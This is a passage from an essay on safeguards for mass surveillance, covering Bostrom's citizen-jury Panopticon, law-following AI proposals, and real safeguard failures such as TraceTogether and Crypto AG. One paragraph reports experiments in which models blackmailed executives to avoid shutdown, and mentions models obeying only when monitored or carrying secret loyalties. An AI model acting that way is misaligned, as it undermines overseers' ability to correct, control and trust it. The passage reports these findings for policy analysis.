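Bostrom gives his imagined Panopticon some safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts, can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and helps human supervisors watch the officers who monitor the feeds. In his citizen-jury version, the authorities get the identifiable clip only if at least ten of 100 randomly chosen viewers object to what it shows. A single corrupt officer therefore couldn't open someone's feed without outside support.

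Whether the jury protects innocent people depends on how often its members object to harmless clips. If each of the 100 jurors independently objects to such a clip with probability p, the chance that at least 10 object and the clip goes to the authorities is the sum of C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(100 − k) for every k from 10 to 100.

| Chance that a juror objects | Chance that the clip is forwarded |
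|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 99.8 per cent |

In the earlier example, software raised 8.2 million false alarms in one check of the world's population. The jury would forward about 230,000 of them if jurors wrongly objected 5 per cent of the time, and 4.5 million if they did so 10 per cent of the time.

The last row matters most for abuse. If a fifth of the public distrusted people who wore a certain kind of religious dress and objected whenever they saw it, the jury would forward nearly every clip showing it, so a small minority's prejudice would be enough to send innocent people to the police.

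Requiring 20 objections would cut the forwarding rate from 55 to 0.2 per cent when each juror has a 10 per cent chance of objecting. But it would let more plotters through. If a real plotter's clip looked suspicious to only 15 per cent of people, the jury would forward it 94 per cent of the time under Bostrom's rule and 11 per cent under the stricter one.

Anonymity would also be imperfect, because a juror might recognize a voice or a kitchen. Whoever ran the system could still choose which clips the jurors saw, so outsiders would have to check that choice too.

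### AI that puts the law above its leaders

Another safeguard would be an AI enforcer that refuses illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents, especially in government, should serve their superiors only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A law-following surveillance system would refuse to run a search that no judge had approved, even if the president demanded it.

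Earlier proposals often assumed that programmers would have to translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, and that future models could keep up with changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. They prefer law to a company's moral principles partly because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle disputes about what those laws mean.

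Refusal matters more in government because punishment afterwards is a weak restraint there. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) notes that officials often have legal immunity, that the public usually pays the damages, and that a president can pardon crimes. In addition, the threat of prison does not deter an AI agent. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want governments to verify, before giving AI agents power, that the agents will obey the law even when told not to.

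Surveillance would probably involve many AI agents. One agency's agent might pass a name to another agency's agent, which would need the terms of the judge's approval. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes technical infrastructure that would apply the law to each act as it happens. It finds that no existing system neatly assigns responsibility for what agents do across organizations, and it leaves open how to settle conflicts between an organization's own agents.

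Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will obey. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites Anthropic experiments in which some models, placed in invented scenarios, blackmailed executives to avoid being shut down. The models had acknowledged that this was wrong, and directly instructing them not to do it reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. A model might also obey the law only while it thinks someone is monitoring it, or someone could have trained it to have a secret loyalty.

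An AI that obeyed the law perfectly would protect people only as well as the law does. A ruler who controlled the legislature and the courts could legalize the persecution of opponents, and the AI would then carry it out. Human officers have sometimes refused orders that were probably legal. Replacing them with an AI that put the law above everything else would remove that protection, along with the risk that illegal orders are carried out.

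### How safeguards fail

Technical limits determine what an existing system can do, while political limits determine who may change it or build another. In the laboratory example, the court can't read the purchases from its own pieces, even if a judge wants to. But encryption can't stop a legislature from ordering the suppliers to hand over their customer lists.

Singapore relied on a political limit when its government assured people in 2020 that data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, would be used only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. After a public outcry, parliament restricted police use to serious crimes such as murder, but many people had already joined under the original assurance.

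Germany's Luca contact-tracing app had a safeguard similar to a split key. It encrypted visitors' contact details so that a restaurant and the local health office had to cooperate to read them. In late 2021, police in Mainz wanted to find witnesses to a fatal fall outside a restaurant. The health office treated the case as if it were an infection, the restaurant cooperated, and the police got the details of 21 people. The law prohibited this, but the encryption could not prevent it once both key-holders agreed.

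Collusion is harder when more key-holders must agree to grant access. Suppose access requires three of five key-holders, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving in to improper pressure. The chance that at least three give in is about 0.9 per cent. Requiring all five would cut it to one in 100,000. But if each also had a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in a real emergency, a system that needed all five would fail 41 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the holders are independent. If one president appointed all five, they might all give in together, and the chance of improper access could be close to 10 per cent under either rule.

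In an emergency, officials may bypass the safeguards. In the late 1990s, NSA staff developed ThinThread, a system that analysed communications but kept Americans' identities encrypted until a court approved their release. The agency never fully deployed it. William Binney, one of its designers, says that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the NSA reused part of it without the privacy protections.

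A hidden flaw can defeat a safeguard without anyone changing the rules. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. They rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. Independent experts could inspect the code and hardware of a surveillance system, and rival countries could each build part of it. That would make sabotage harder, but some accidental flaws would probably remain.

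A tyrant could use even a flawless system. Trask and colleagues warn that their tools are "morally agnostic". A government could use the laboratory search to find everyone who had bought three banned books without learning anything about anyone else. Such precise repression might provoke less resistance than mass spying, because most people would lose no privacy.

How much harm a copy without the safeguards could do depends on what the original system collects. A copy of the laboratory search would reveal who bought certain products, which would do little to help a ruler crush an opposition party, while a copy of the High-tech Panopticon would show the ruler nearly everything that everyone did.
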